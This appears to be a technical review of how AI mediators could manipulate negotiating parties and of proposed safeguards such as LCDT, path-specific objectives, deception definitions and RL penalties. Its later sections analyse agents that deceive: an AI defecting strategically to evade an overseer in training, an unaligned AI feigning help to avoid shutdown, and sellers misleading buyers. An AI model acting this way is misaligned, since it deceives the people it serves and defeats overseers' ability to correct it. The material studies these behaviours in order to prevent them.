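The highest possible conviction rate is therefore the initial probability of guilt divided by the threshold for conviction, which is 30/50, or 60%. If the judge required 90% certainty, the prosecutor could get convictions in at most a third of cases. A person who demands stronger evidence before agreeing to a proposal is harder to manipulate, but will also turn down more good proposals.

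Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has to choose the investigation openly and cannot falsify its results. Being able to withhold results would not help the prosecutor if the judge knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever is reported. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating with a rational judge would gain the prosecutor more. A judge who forgot that the prosecutor had designed the evidence could be misled more often.

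An experiment suggests that people behave somewhat like this. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that persuaders used imprecise tests, as the theory predicts, and that the people they were trying to persuade followed their suggestions.

### When two parties must both agree

Suppose a mediator is helping two firms that could earn 100 from a joint project, and each would get 20 without a deal. If both must consent and know their alternatives, the mediator can propose any split that gives each firm at least 21. A mediator that secretly favoured one firm would propose 79 for it and 21 for the other. Requiring consent ensures that neither firm does worse than it would without a deal, but not that either gets any particular share of the remaining 60.

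The guarantee also depends on what the firms believe. If the mediator persuades the disadvantaged firm that it would get only 5 without a deal, the firm will accept 6. It then ends up 14 worse off than if it had refused, even though it agreed voluntarily and the mediator only talked.

It is harder to mislead a firm that reasons like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge. Suppose the firm thinks its payoff without a deal is equally likely to be 0 or 40, and the mediator commissions an honest study to find out which. If the answer is 0, the mediator can offer 1, but if it is 40, the mediator has to offer 41. The average is 21, the same as the mediator would have to offer without the study.

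Persuasion helps more when the mediator cannot adjust the terms. Suppose the deal on the table is worth 30 to the firm, and refusing has a 30% chance of being worth 20 and a 70% chance of being worth 40. Refusing is worth 34 on average, so the firm refuses. A study with the same pattern of errors as the prosecutor's investigation would lead the firm to accept 60% of the time. Each time it accepted, the firm would consider accepting and refusing equally good.

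*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) combines the prosecutor's power over evidence with the agenda setter's power over proposals. In its model, a proposer wants to move a policy from 0 to 100, and another person can veto the change. Neither knows the veto holder's ideal policy. The veto holder accepts a proposal if it is at least as close to the expected ideal as the status quo is.

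Suppose the veto holder's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from −60 to 100, averaging 20. Without evidence, the proposer can get 40. It does better with a study that reveals only whether the ideal is above about −33. Five times out of six it is, and the expected ideal is then 33, so the veto holder will accept 67. With or without the study, the veto holder expects to be no better off than under the status quo.

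If the ideal could never be below 0, the proposer would do best to provide no evidence. Kim and colleagues find that persuasion is most valuable when the two sides seem to want very different things. A mediator's control over evidence is therefore most dangerous when people are most likely to think they need a mediator.

The problem remains when more parties have a veto. In *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, Bardhi and Guo (2018) study a persuader who needs every voter's approval. If the persuader can tailor each voter's evidence to everyone's circumstances, it leaves the most demanding voters indifferent between approving and refusing. If each voter's evidence can depend only on that voter's own circumstances, the persuader gives the most demanding voters good information and gets some of the others to approve without any.

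### The cost of distrust

People who know a proposer may be exploiting them can refuse, but then they also lose good deals. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) calculates how large this loss can be. In its example, a proposer finds eight workable policies and puts one forward. Each policy is worth some amount x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, so any policy with x above 2 harms the responder. The values of x are random and average 1, so a policy picked at random would usually benefit both sides.

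The responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal, and otherwise must decide without evaluating it. In equilibrium, the proposer offers something that benefits both sides about 84% of the time, but a responder who cannot evaluate the proposal accepts only about 17% of the time. Overall, 34% of proposals are accepted. If the responder trusted the proposer more, the proposer would be tempted to exploit that trust more often.

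| How the proposer selects a policy | Proposer's average payoff | Responder's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Only from policies that benefit both sides | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| At random | 0.90 | 1.03 |

Even a selfish proposer would therefore gain from a restriction on its choices, provided that the responder could verify the restriction. A planner that maximised the Nash product would choose the policy with x closest to 1, which would give each side about 1. This gives the operator of a mediator a financial reason to adopt a cooperative objective. A mediator that merely announced that it was fair would be in the same position as the proposer who chooses freely, because the responder could not verify the claim.

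Offering the responder a menu of options can also help both sides, but only if the menu is broad enough. Ali, Mihm and Siga find that a narrow menu can be even less likely to be accepted than a single proposal. Both sides can also gain if the responder is more often able to evaluate proposals. Paying for each party to have its own adviser could therefore benefit an honest mediator as well as the parties.

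### Rival proposers and independent information

Competition removes the setter's monopoly in Romer and Rosenthal's example, but its effect on information is less certain. Gentzkow and Kamenica show in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) that adding persuaders can increase or reduce what people learn, depending on what evidence each can produce. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), they find that competition tends to increase what people learn if every persuader can run any test, including one whose results are linked to a rival's.

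Persuaders with directly opposed interests are the most useful. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, find that in most such cases the truth is fully revealed. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) reaches a similar result for rivals who each want a customer to choose their proposal: the more rivals there are, the more each reveals. In Wu and Ye's experiment, two competing persuaders together also revealed more than a single persuader did.

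These results suggest giving each party an AI adviser that works only for that party. Running two copies of the same mediator would add little if both had the same bias. But advisers on opposing sides each have an incentive to search for ways to defeat the other side, which a neutral mediator was supposed to avoid.

Independent information helps even without a rival. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is exactly undecided after an incriminating result, so a little more evidence is valuable. If another test cleared half of the 30 innocent people the investigation incriminated, the judge would be right in 85 cases out of 100 instead of 70. But a prosecutor expecting this test would redesign the investigation to allow for it. In a negotiation, the most useful information is what each party would actually get without a deal, and the mediator may be a party's only source for it.

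Parties can also benefit from keeping their preferences private. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, the setter can ask for exactly 80 only because it knows the voter's ideal is 50. If it were unsure, it might ask for too much and be refused. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) finds that a proposer who is unsure what a veto holder wants often does best by offering a full range of options and letting the veto holder pick their favourite. A planner with an accurate model of its counterpart would lack this reason to be generous. Privacy becomes less useful as talks go on because, as *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) points out, the proposer learns more from each rejection about what the other side wants.

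## A bargaining mediator that never sees the parties' utilities

If people are safer when a proposer knows less about them, a mediator could try to find a fair deal without learning how much each party values each outcome. Gupta, Murthy and colleagues (2025) designed such a mediator in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*. It asks each party which way they would most like the current proposal to move, adjusts the proposal, and asks again. It also needs to know each party's ideal outcome, but nobody has to say how much they would gain or lose.

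Privacy is one reason for this design. Another is that people often know which of two outcomes they prefer but can't put a number on either. Even when they can, one person's numbers may not be comparable with another's.

### Why directions are not enough for the usual solutions

A proposal is a list of numbers x, such as a pay rise and a cut in working hours. Each party i has a hidden cost ℓ_i(x), which is lower for outcomes it likes better. The mediator has access to a "direction oracle", which gives

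O_i(x) = −∇ℓ_i(x) / ‖∇ℓ_i(x)‖.

The gradient ∇ℓ_i points in the direction that raises the cost fastest, so the minus sign gives the direction the party likes best. Dividing by the gradient's length gives every answer length 1, however strongly the party cares, except at the party's ideal outcome, where the answer is zero.

A mediator improving the Nash product step by step would move the proposal in the direction −Σ ∇ℓ_i / (d_i − ℓ_i), where d_i is party i's loss if there is no deal. It would therefore need the length of each gradient and each party's gain so far. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, another standard answer to bargaining problems, gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and calculating these fractions also requires utilities.

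Gupta and colleagues prove that no algorithm with access only to directions can find either solution in every standard bargaining game. In a version of their example, two villages at opposite ends of a one-kilometre road must agree on where to put a bus stop. If the stop is x kilometres from the first village, the villages' utilities are −x² and −(1 − x)², and each has a utility of −1 without a deal. Both solutions put the stop halfway.

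Now suppose the first village's cost is x⁴, so that it minds moderate distances less. Each village still wants the stop closer, so the mediator receives the same answers as before. But the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. An algorithm that receives the same answers in both games will choose the same place in both, so it must get each solution wrong in at least one game. The general proof also changes one party's costs while preserving their order, which changes the length of the gradient but not its direction.

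### How the algorithm reaches a deal

The simplest approach would be to add up the arrows and move the proposal that way. On the road, however, the two arrows always cancel out, so the bus stop would stay wherever it started. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, DiBS (Direction-based Bargaining Solution), gives each arrow a weight equal to the distance between the current proposal and that party's ideal, x_i*:

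x_{k+1} = x_k + α_k · Σ ‖x_k − x_i*‖ · O_i(x_k), summed over the parties.

α_k sets the step size. If the bus stop starts at 0.2, the first village pulls it back with a strength of 0.2 and the second pulls it forward with a strength of 0.8. With α_k = ¼, the stop moves to 0.35, then to 0.425, and eventually settles at 0.5.

With two issues, the algorithm can also find trades. Suppose a union wants a raise of $1 an hour and a working week one hour shorter, and the employer wants neither. With p for the raise in dollars and h for the cut in hours, let the employer's hidden cost be p² + 4h² and the union's 4(1 − p)² + (1 − h)². The employer minds more about hours and the union more about pay. Starting from half of each demand, with α = ¼, the first three rounds are:

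| Round | Proposal (p, h) | Employer's weighted arrow | Union's weighted arrow | New proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.17, −0.69 | +0.69, +0.17 | 0.63, 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.63, 0.37 | −0.28, −0.67 | +0.67, +0.28 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.73, 0.27 | −0.43, −0.65 | +0.65, +0.43 | 0.78, 0.22 |

The proposal settles at a raise of 80 cents and a cut of 12 minutes. Each side's cost falls from 1.25 to 0.80, although the mediator never learns either formula.

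With two parties, DiBS stops when the arrows point in opposite directions and the proposal is equally far from both ideals. It therefore uses distance instead of comparing gains, and distance depends on the units. If the mediator measured the cut in minutes instead of hours, DiBS would settle at a raise of 94 cents and a cut of 30 minutes. The employer's cost would be 1.89 and the union's 0.26, even though neither side's preferences had changed. A mediator that secretly favoured the union could therefore choose units that help it while following the algorithm exactly.

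Some outside standard of this kind is hard to avoid. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes Lloyd Shapley's theorem that any two-party rule based only on the order of the parties' payoffs must either let one party dictate the outcome or always choose no deal. The theorem doesn't apply to DiBS because DiBS also uses distances between proposals.

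DiBS ignores what happens if talks fail. A party therefore can't improve its result by threatening the other, and the mediator doesn't need the selfish search that DeepMind's Diplomacy agents ran to estimate the disagreement point. But the result can leave a party worse off than no deal would. If the employer expected a cost of only 0.5 without an agreement, it would reject the 80 cents and 12 minutes.

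### The convergence proof and the experiments

Gupta and colleagues prove that DiBS has at least one resting point and that, at any resting point, no small change would help everyone. Changing a party's costs doesn't affect the result if the costs still rank the outcomes in the same order. Their main theorem is that DiBS approaches its resting points from any starting point if the steps shrink at a suitable rate and each party's cost is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no flat parts).

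The proof of that theorem has a gap. It relies on the combined pull on the proposal getting steadily weaker, but checks this only for movements along a party's arrow or at right angles to it. For movements in between, the pull can get stronger if some parties care far more about one issue than another. The theorem may still be true, but it is not yet safe to rely on for parties with very uneven priorities. It also doesn't establish how long convergence takes, and if there are several resting points, the result may depend on where the talks start.

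In one experiment, ten simulated agents had to agree on their positions in a plane. All of them wanted to be near the centre, but the odd-numbered and even-numbered agents preferred to keep away from each other. DiBS, the Nash solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution all found balanced arrangements. When the researchers exaggerated the odd-numbered agents' cost functions by squaring them, the two standard solutions shifted in those agents' favour, but DiBS did not.

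In another experiment, ten simulated investors shared a fund of up to 50 stocks. The mediator estimated each investor's preferred direction by asking which of two portfolios they liked better. More questions gave more accurate results, and more stocks made the task harder. Even with very few questions, the fund typically ended closer than it started to the result that exact directions would have produced.

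The most accurate version allowed 10,000 questions per investor in each of up to 1,000 rounds. No person would answer that many, so an AI proxy would probably have to. The proxy would need a detailed model of its owner's preferences. A mediator that could inspect the proxy could see those preferences, so it would no longer be restricted in any useful sense.

### What a series of directions reveals

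On a single issue, directions reveal a party's ideal and little else. In Romer and Rosenthal's budget example, the agenda setter would learn from them that the voter's ideal is 50, but not that the voter would accept as much as 80.

With two or more issues, enough directions reveal a party's whole ranking of the outcomes. The mediator can take a small step at right angles to the employer's arrow, which leaves the employer about equally satisfied, then ask for a new arrow and step again. Repeating this traces a curve of deals that the employer likes equally. *Topological Complexity of Manifolds of Preferences* (1986) notes that a full set of such curves, marked to show which side is better, corresponds to exactly one ranking, although many utility functions fit that ranking.

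A mediator may need very few answers if it assumes the preferences have a particular form. The employer's first arrow in the table points four times as strongly towards protecting hours as towards protecting pay. If the mediator guesses that the cost is a weighted sum of squares, this one answer gives it the weights 1 and 4, which are enough to rank every possible deal for the employer. If the cost can be any quadratic function, n answers about suitably varied proposals are enough for n issues. The simulated investors differed only in which of eight periods of stock data they used and in one number for their attitude to risk. A mediator that knew this could usually have identified the period and the number from one exact direction.

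A mediator can exploit a party if it knows only how that party ranks possible deals, without seeing its utilities. Suppose the mediator secretly favours the union and asks one more question, which reveals that the employer thinks having no deal is just as bad as paying the full dollar with no cut in hours. The mediator can then propose a raise of 85 cents and a cut of 16 minutes, which the employer would only just accept. Compared with the DiBS result, this deal lowers the union's cost from 0.80 to 0.63 and raises the employer's from 0.80 to 1.00.

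The mediator can't tell from directions how people feel about risk. Suppose two people both want as much money as possible, but one has utility x for an amount x and the other has utility √x. If refusing an offer means an even chance of 100 or nothing, the first person will accept no less than 50. The second will accept 25, because √25 is 5, the average of √0 and √100. Both would give the mediator the same directions, so it couldn't tell which one it could pressure by making the alternative look risky. It could find out by asking them to compare gambles.

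### Sellers and traders that learn from choices

Other researchers have built self-interested planners that learn from people's choices alone. *Watch and Learn* (Roth, Ullman and Wu, 2015) shows how a seller can find its most profitable prices by watching what a buyer purchases. In the paper's simplest example, x units are worth √x to the buyer and cost the seller x to produce. The seller's profit is highest at a price of 2, which gives the buyer half the net benefit it would get at a price of 1. Without knowing the buyer's utility, the seller picks a quantity to test, adjusts the price until the buyer chooses that quantity, and uses the resulting profit to pick a better quantity.

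Roth and colleagues' method also works for a city that sets road tolls to reduce total travel time without knowing how congestion affects each road. The seller and the city learn in the same way and differ only in their objective. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (Amin, Cummings and colleagues, 2014) presents an earlier algorithm in which the seller first infers what the buyer wants and then sets prices for profit.

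Three of DiBS's designers had already built a trader that learns from acceptances and refusals. In *Sequential Resource Trading Using Comparison-Based Gradient Estimation* (Murthy, Karabag and Topcu, 2024), the program makes only offers that benefit itself, and chooses them so that each refusal rules out about half of the directions its partner might prefer. In 145 sessions, people traded three kinds of fruit with this program or with one of two simpler ones. It completed about ten trades per session, compared with four for a program that pursued its own gain more greedily and six for one that made random offers.

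Participants did not always benefit from the trades they accepted. They had set a target for how much of each fruit they wanted and earned a bonus for getting close to it. When a participant and the new program wanted similar things, about two thirds of the trades the participant accepted made them worse off by the researchers' measure. With the simpler programs, the share was over 90%. Only nine people were in this situation with the new program, and Murthy and colleagues suggest that the measure may not have captured what participants wanted. If it did, being able to refuse trades did not protect participants very well, even in a simple game with money at stake.

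### When the parties mislead the mediator

The parties can also deceive the mediator. Suppose it divides 100 between two people by the Nash product, and each gets nothing without a deal. If the first person's utility is √x and the second's is simply the amount received, the mediator maximises √x · (100 − x), which gives the first person 33.3. If the first person instead reports a utility of x, the mediator maximises x · (100 − x) and gives each of them 50. The first person's share depends on both reports:

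| | Second person reports the amount | Second person reports its square root |
|---|---|---|
| First person reports the amount | 50 | 66.7 |
| First person reports its square root | 33.3 | 50 |

Each party does better by appearing indifferent to risk, whatever the other reports. Crawford and Varian (1979) proved a general version of this result in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. If the mediator knows how each party ranks the outcomes, each does best under the Nash rule by reporting the least risk-averse utility allowed. Parties dividing a single good end up with equal shares.

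DiBS would choose 50 immediately, because one person's ideal is 100 and the other's is 0. It doesn't take attitudes to risk as input, so neither person can gain by lying about them. But the parties can lie about their ideals and give directions to match. If the first village's true ideal were 0.3 and the second's were 1, DiBS would put the bus stop at 0.65. The first village could move it to 0.5 by claiming an ideal of 0.

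The road's length limits how far a village can exaggerate, but not every negotiation has such a limit. If each party wants the outcome to be as close as possible to its ideal, DiBS chooses the average of the reported ideals. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that one party can move an average anywhere by making an extreme enough report. They study a rule that gives every party's arrow the same strength, however far away its ideal is. Under this rule, a dishonest minority cannot drag the result arbitrarily far, although a single party can still gain by lying. But this rule also leaves the bus stop wherever it started. Weighting the arrows by distance makes DiBS fairer between two honest parties but easier for a dishonest one to manipulate.

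To correct for lies, a mediator would need a much richer model of the parties. An honest person with utility x and a dishonest one with utility √x submit the same report, so the mediator can't tell them apart from the report alone. It would have to work out what each kind of person stood to gain from each possible report under the mediation rule. It would also have to predict how people would respond to its corrections, since discounting every claim would encourage them to exaggerate more. If it succeeded, it would know who was bluffing and how much less they would accept, which is the information an adversarial planner would look for.

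The designer can do some of this work in advance by choosing a rule under which lying gains little, so the mediator needs no model of dishonest parties. This is harder when the parties are dividing several goods and can misreport how they rank the outcomes. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, notes that no report is then best regardless of what the others say. But Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that when parties misreport strategically, some equilibria give them what they would have bought in a market with equal budgets. Kıbrıs suggests that a planner could steer parties towards market outcomes by letting them report only fixed rates of exchange between goods. The mediator could then take the reports at face value, but each party would have to predict the others' reports.

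## A decision rule that ignores the planner's influence on other agents

Designers could make a planner safer by having it disregard some of what it knows about its counterparts when it decides, rather than by withholding information from it, as with a mediator that never sees the parties' utilities. In 2021, researchers on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, proposed such a rule, called LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory. An agent that follows LCDT chooses as though nothing it does could affect anyone else's decisions. The researchers wanted to rule out deception without having to define it, and an agent that sees no way to change what others do has no reason to deceive them.

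### Causal diagrams and the cut

A causal diagram represents decisions, chance events and payoffs as points, with an arrow from each point to whatever it directly affects. An agent using ordinary causal decision theory traces the arrows leading out of its decision and picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

The diagram also shows what an agent has a reason to control. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of the video game Pong, in which a player gains by sending the ball where the opponent can't reach it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates a theorem that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision through that thing to the agent's payoff, so removing every such path removes the incentive.

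LCDT removes the last arrow on each path from the agent's decision to another agent's decision or to one of the agent's own later decisions. The agent still accounts for its effects on everything else.

Something has to replace the missing arrow. LCDT uses a prior, a fixed set of probabilities for what the LCDT agent itself will do, and averages the other agent's responses over it:

P̄(r) = Σ π(a′) · P(r | a′), summed over all actions a′

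Here π(a′) is the prior probability of action a′, and P(r | a′) is the probability that the counterpart replies to it with r. The agent then picks the action a that maximises Σ P̄(r) · U(a, r), summed over the possible replies, where U is its payoff. P̄(r) is the same for every action, whereas an ordinary planner would use P(r | a), which changes with the action it is considering.

The agent ignores its influence on people only when it chooses an action. The rest of the time, it can keep and improve an accurate model of that influence. An operator could therefore undo the restriction by skipping one step in the calculation. The agent itself would have no reason to do so, because it also ignores its influence on its own future decisions.

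### A problem in which deception pays

In one of the proposers' test problems, an agent earns points by making the same choices as a person. Suppose there are ten rounds, each with two options. In the first nine, the agent knows what the person will choose and earns 1 point for a match. A match in the last round is worth 40 points. If the agent got all nine earlier rounds wrong, the person will copy its last choice. Otherwise, the person will choose by tossing a coin.

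| | Right in the first nine rounds | Wrong in the first nine rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Points from the first nine rounds | 9 | 0 |
| Expected total under causal decision theory | 9 + 20 = 29 | 0 + 40 = 40 |
| Expected total under LCDT | 9 + 20 = 29 | 0 + 20 = 20 |

An agent using causal decision theory deliberately fails nine easy rounds to make the person predictable in the tenth. An LCDT agent with an even prior expects 20 from the last round regardless of what it does in the earlier rounds, so it answers the easy rounds correctly.

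In another problem, the agent can't tell whether it is in training, with an overseer, or in deployment, without one. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game. Cooperating in training leads to deployment, where defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns nothing. With one stage of each kind, an agent that could fix its policy in advance would do best to defect with probability 5/8, which would get it past the overseer with probability 3/8. An LCDT agent assumes its behaviour has no effect on the overseer but still counts the 4 points for defecting in deployment, so it always defects and the overseer catches it.

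LCDT's proposers count this as a success. They expect LCDT only to make an agent behave as badly in testing as it would later, so that its developers can correct it. They don't expect it to give the agent good goals.

### A mediator with no reason to prefer any proposal

The proposers admit that an LCDT agent could not even ask a person to open a door, because it would treat the person's response as unaffected by the request. If its reward were a person's approval, it would be indifferent between a good answer and a bad one.

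Suppose a mediator can offer a union and an employer either a modest deal, worth 8 to them in total, which they would sign 90% of the time, or an ambitious one, worth 10, which they would sign 20% of the time. An ordinary welfare-maximising planner expects 7.2 from the modest deal and 2 from the ambitious one, so it proposes the modest deal. If the parties carry out the deal themselves, the proposal can affect the outcome only through their decisions. An LCDT planner ignores its influence on those decisions, so with an even prior over the two proposals it expects 4.6 from either and has no reason to prefer one.

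The result changes if a signed proposal takes effect automatically. The terms then affect the outcome directly, and LCDT removes only the arrow from the proposal to the decision to sign. The planner assigns both deals a 55% chance of being signed, calculates an expected value of 4.4 for the modest deal and 5.5 for the ambitious one, and proposes the ambitious deal, which the parties will probably refuse. If its objective counted only the employer's interests, it would propose the lowest wage it could name. Ignoring its influence on the union would prevent it from searching for the lowest offer the union would sign, but would also make it useless to the employer.

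According to the original LCDT proposal, the decision rule is best used for imitation. In the proposal's simplest problem, a person picks one option a quarter of the time and another three quarters of the time, and an LCDT agent correctly copies the more likely choice. An LCDT mediator could similarly predict what a respected human mediator would propose and propose the same. Its success would depend only on matching that prediction, so it would gain nothing by manipulating the parties. But it would reproduce any manipulation the human would have used.

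### Exploiting a choice without changing it

LCDT stops a planner from looking for ways to change a counterpart's decision, but the planner can still exploit a decision it expects anyway. In Pong, it would aim the ball where it expected the opponent not to be.

Because orders in Diplomacy take effect simultaneously, one player's order cannot influence which order another player chooses in the same turn. DeepMind's Conditional Deviator could therefore still search for profitable betrayals under LCDT. It might even betray more readily, because it would ignore its influence on whether the Sanctioning Agents retaliate later.

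A critic of the proposal described a subtler trick. Suppose you are about to press button A or button B, and the agent expects you to press A. It can't count on changing your choice, but it can rewire the buttons so that A does what B used to do. Similarly, a mediator could predict which of two drafts the employer would sign, then swap their terms.

One of the proposers replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, so developers would notice it during training. The critic agreed that the agent would not hide it, but pointed out that developers can correct only the tricks they notice, so the tricks left after several rounds of correction would be the ones nobody had spotted.

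### Finding the agents and planning ahead

LCDT needs a diagram with the agents marked. In a learned model, one variable may describe a whole room, including the people in it. If the model represents a person as a collection of physical parts, none of them marked as an agent, LCDT has no links to cut and permits deception. Its proposers suggest training the system to copy how people attribute agency, since people tend to see agents where there are none, which is the safer mistake. Even imperfect marking would prevent some manipulation. A mediator at least knows who the parties are, though it might overlook a union's members or an employer's lawyers.

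Cutting the arrows to the agent's own later decisions also makes it hard to plan several steps ahead. Asking a party about its priorities helps a mediator only if the party answers and the mediator then makes a better proposal. LCDT cuts both links, so the mediator has no reason to ask. Longer plans are still possible if they don't depend on influencing anyone and the prior makes the agent likely to continue them. The proposal gives the example of an agent that starts building a factory because it expects its later self to finish it, but leaves open where this prior should come from.

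*MONA* (2025) describes another way to restrict planning ahead. Training rewards each action for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how much it improves later prospects. An overseer could therefore reward a mediator for asking a useful question without the mediator learning to plan the whole conversation. The mediator could still learn to mislead the overseer in a single step, but *MONA* treats this as easier to fix.

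Critics also objected that the cut can leave an LCDT agent's expectations inconsistent. If it burns your kite, it may be almost certain that the kite is gone and still expect you to fly it. One proposer accepted the inconsistency because it appears only when the agent decides and doesn't affect what it learns. But an agent that ignores its effects on people's choices may do them great harm for a tiny gain elsewhere. The proposers again relied on training to reveal such behaviour. One of them came to agree that even imitation may not be safe, because simulating a person may require building parts that themselves count as agents. LCDT would then ignore the simulator's influence on its own simulation.

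### Cutting only chosen paths

A designer can cut fewer paths. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method, path-specific objectives, trains an agent to ignore any benefit that it gets by way of the delicate part. If Z is the state of that part and ā is some default action, the agent scores each action a by

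U(a, Z(ā)) instead of U(a, Z(a)).

It thus counts the direct effects of its action while treating the delicate part as though it had taken the default action.

In the simplest example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent scores the short way as though the person were still there, so it goes the long way. It still takes the short way if the person falls in by accident, because it responds to changes in the delicate part without trying to cause them.

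A mediator could treat the parties' beliefs in this way while still predicting whether they will accept its proposals. In the earlier example of two firms sharing 100, a biased mediator gained by persuading one firm that it would get only 5 rather than 20 without a deal. If the mediator has to score its offer of 6 as though the firm still expected 20, it will predict a refusal and gain nothing from the lie. It can still offer that firm 21, which the firm would accept without any change in its beliefs.

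This restriction also removes the incentive to correct mistakes. If each firm wrongly believes it would earn 60 alone, no division of 100 will satisfy both. Learning the truth would make a deal possible, but a mediator that treats their beliefs as fixed assigns no value to telling them.

Removing a planner's incentive to influence other agents does not remove its influence on them. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a service that recommends articles to users, who grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some change. The method is therefore safe only if unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. The Habermas Machine gives reason for caution, because participants' opinions shifted although nobody had trained it to shift them. Designers also have to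 draw the causal diagram and decide what is delicate, and they usually need further assumptions to measure the effects along a chosen path by experiment.

### Defining an incentive to deceive

A designer who wants to block false beliefs and allow true ones needs a definition of deception. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) offers one that compares what a person does with what they would do if they could see the fact in question.

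Their main example is an AI that is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences or not, and knows which. It chooses whether to help, and the human then chooses whether to shut it down. An aligned AI gains 1 by helping and loses 1 by not helping, and the reverse is true for an unaligned AI. Either kind gains 10 if the human leaves it on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. The human gains 1 for shutting down an unaligned AI or leaving an aligned one on, and loses 1 otherwise.

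If each kind of AI acted according to its type, the human would shut down any AI that didn't help. An unaligned AI would then get 1 − 10 = −9 by being honest and −1 + 10 = 9 by helping. So both kinds help, the human never shuts either down, and the human's average payoff is 0 instead of 1. The AI has an incentive to deceive because its strategy changes the human's decision, and if the human saw its type, the AI could not change that decision and the human would decide differently.

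Ward and colleagues prove that if an AI affects a person's payoff only through the person's own decisions, the person does best when the AI is truthful. A mediator that sets the terms of a deal doesn't meet this condition, so it can tell a firm the whole truth and still offer it 21 out of 100.

The definition is also too broad for mediation, because it covers concealment and side effects as well as lies. In one example, an AI reports a diamond's location in coordinates so precise that nobody can understand them. The definition counts this as deception even though the AI gains nothing from the confusion. A mediator that kept one party's lowest acceptable price confidential would probably count as deceptive too, since the other party would bargain differently if it knew the price.

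In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) use a later definition that adds intention. Under it, an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes their decision and they hold a false belief that the agent does not share. The researchers tried two ways of preventing this in small games. One was a path-specific objective that removed the agent's influence on the other player during training. The other, called shielding, checked each new strategy for deception in every possible situation and kept the old strategy if it found any.

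Both methods worked in a game where a weak army can bluff by standing its ground. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits its strength. A weak army that retreats invites an attack and gets 1 point, while one that stands its ground gets 2. If the army ignores its influence on the enemy, only the 1 point for retreating affects its choice, so it honestly retreats.

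The other game is closer to mediation, because the agent can gain only by influencing someone else. It sees a number and sends a report to another player, who bets on what the number is. The agent usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong one. The agent learned nothing when the path to the other player was removed, but with shielding it learned to report the number honestly every time.

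So a shield can block deception and keep useful influence, at least in a game this small. However, it needs a detailed counterpart model to compute what the other player believes and what that player would do if they knew the truth. Sahbane and colleagues also kept the other player's strategy fixed, started from a strategy they knew to be safe, and checked every situation, which would be impractical in a real negotiation.

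### Penalising false beliefs in conversation

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a related restriction on language models in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. One model, playing a seller, tries to persuade another, playing a buyer, to view a house. A measure called belief misalignment compares the buyer's beliefs about the house's features with the truth, before and after the conversation. Across four kinds of dialogue, it matched human judgments of deception better than the four other measures tested.

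They then used it as a training signal for the seller:

| Seller | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-trained model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning against false beliefs | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning reduced deception most but made the seller somewhat less successful. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues halved deception with almost no loss of success, so a large part of the standard model's deception was not helping it to persuade. However, the buyers were language models that trusted easily, and the results varied widely between conversations.

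Penalising false beliefs, unlike cutting the path through beliefs, gives the agent a reason to make beliefs more accurate. A mediator trained with this penalty would have an incentive to tell the two overoptimistic firms the truth. It could still favour one side by selecting evidence, because selected evidence can also make beliefs more accurate. For example, the prosecutor's one-sided investigation reduces the judge's average error from 0.42 to 0.30 by this kind of measure.

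Restricting influence in the other direction, from others to the model, can also go too far. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) tried to stop social pressure from changing what a language model reports while still letting evidence change it. Training the model only to resist pressure worked even on unfamiliar wording, but the model almost stopped responding to evidence.

### Separating prediction from planning

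In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose building the restriction into the training process. Their AI estimates the probability of statements about the world, including how people would react to its answers. Training compares these estimates with a fixed body of data and never rewards an answer for what happens after someone reads it, so the predictor can model manipulation without having learned to manipulate.

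Their safety argument is theoretical. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both quantities are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors that training never rewards, but they have not measured either.

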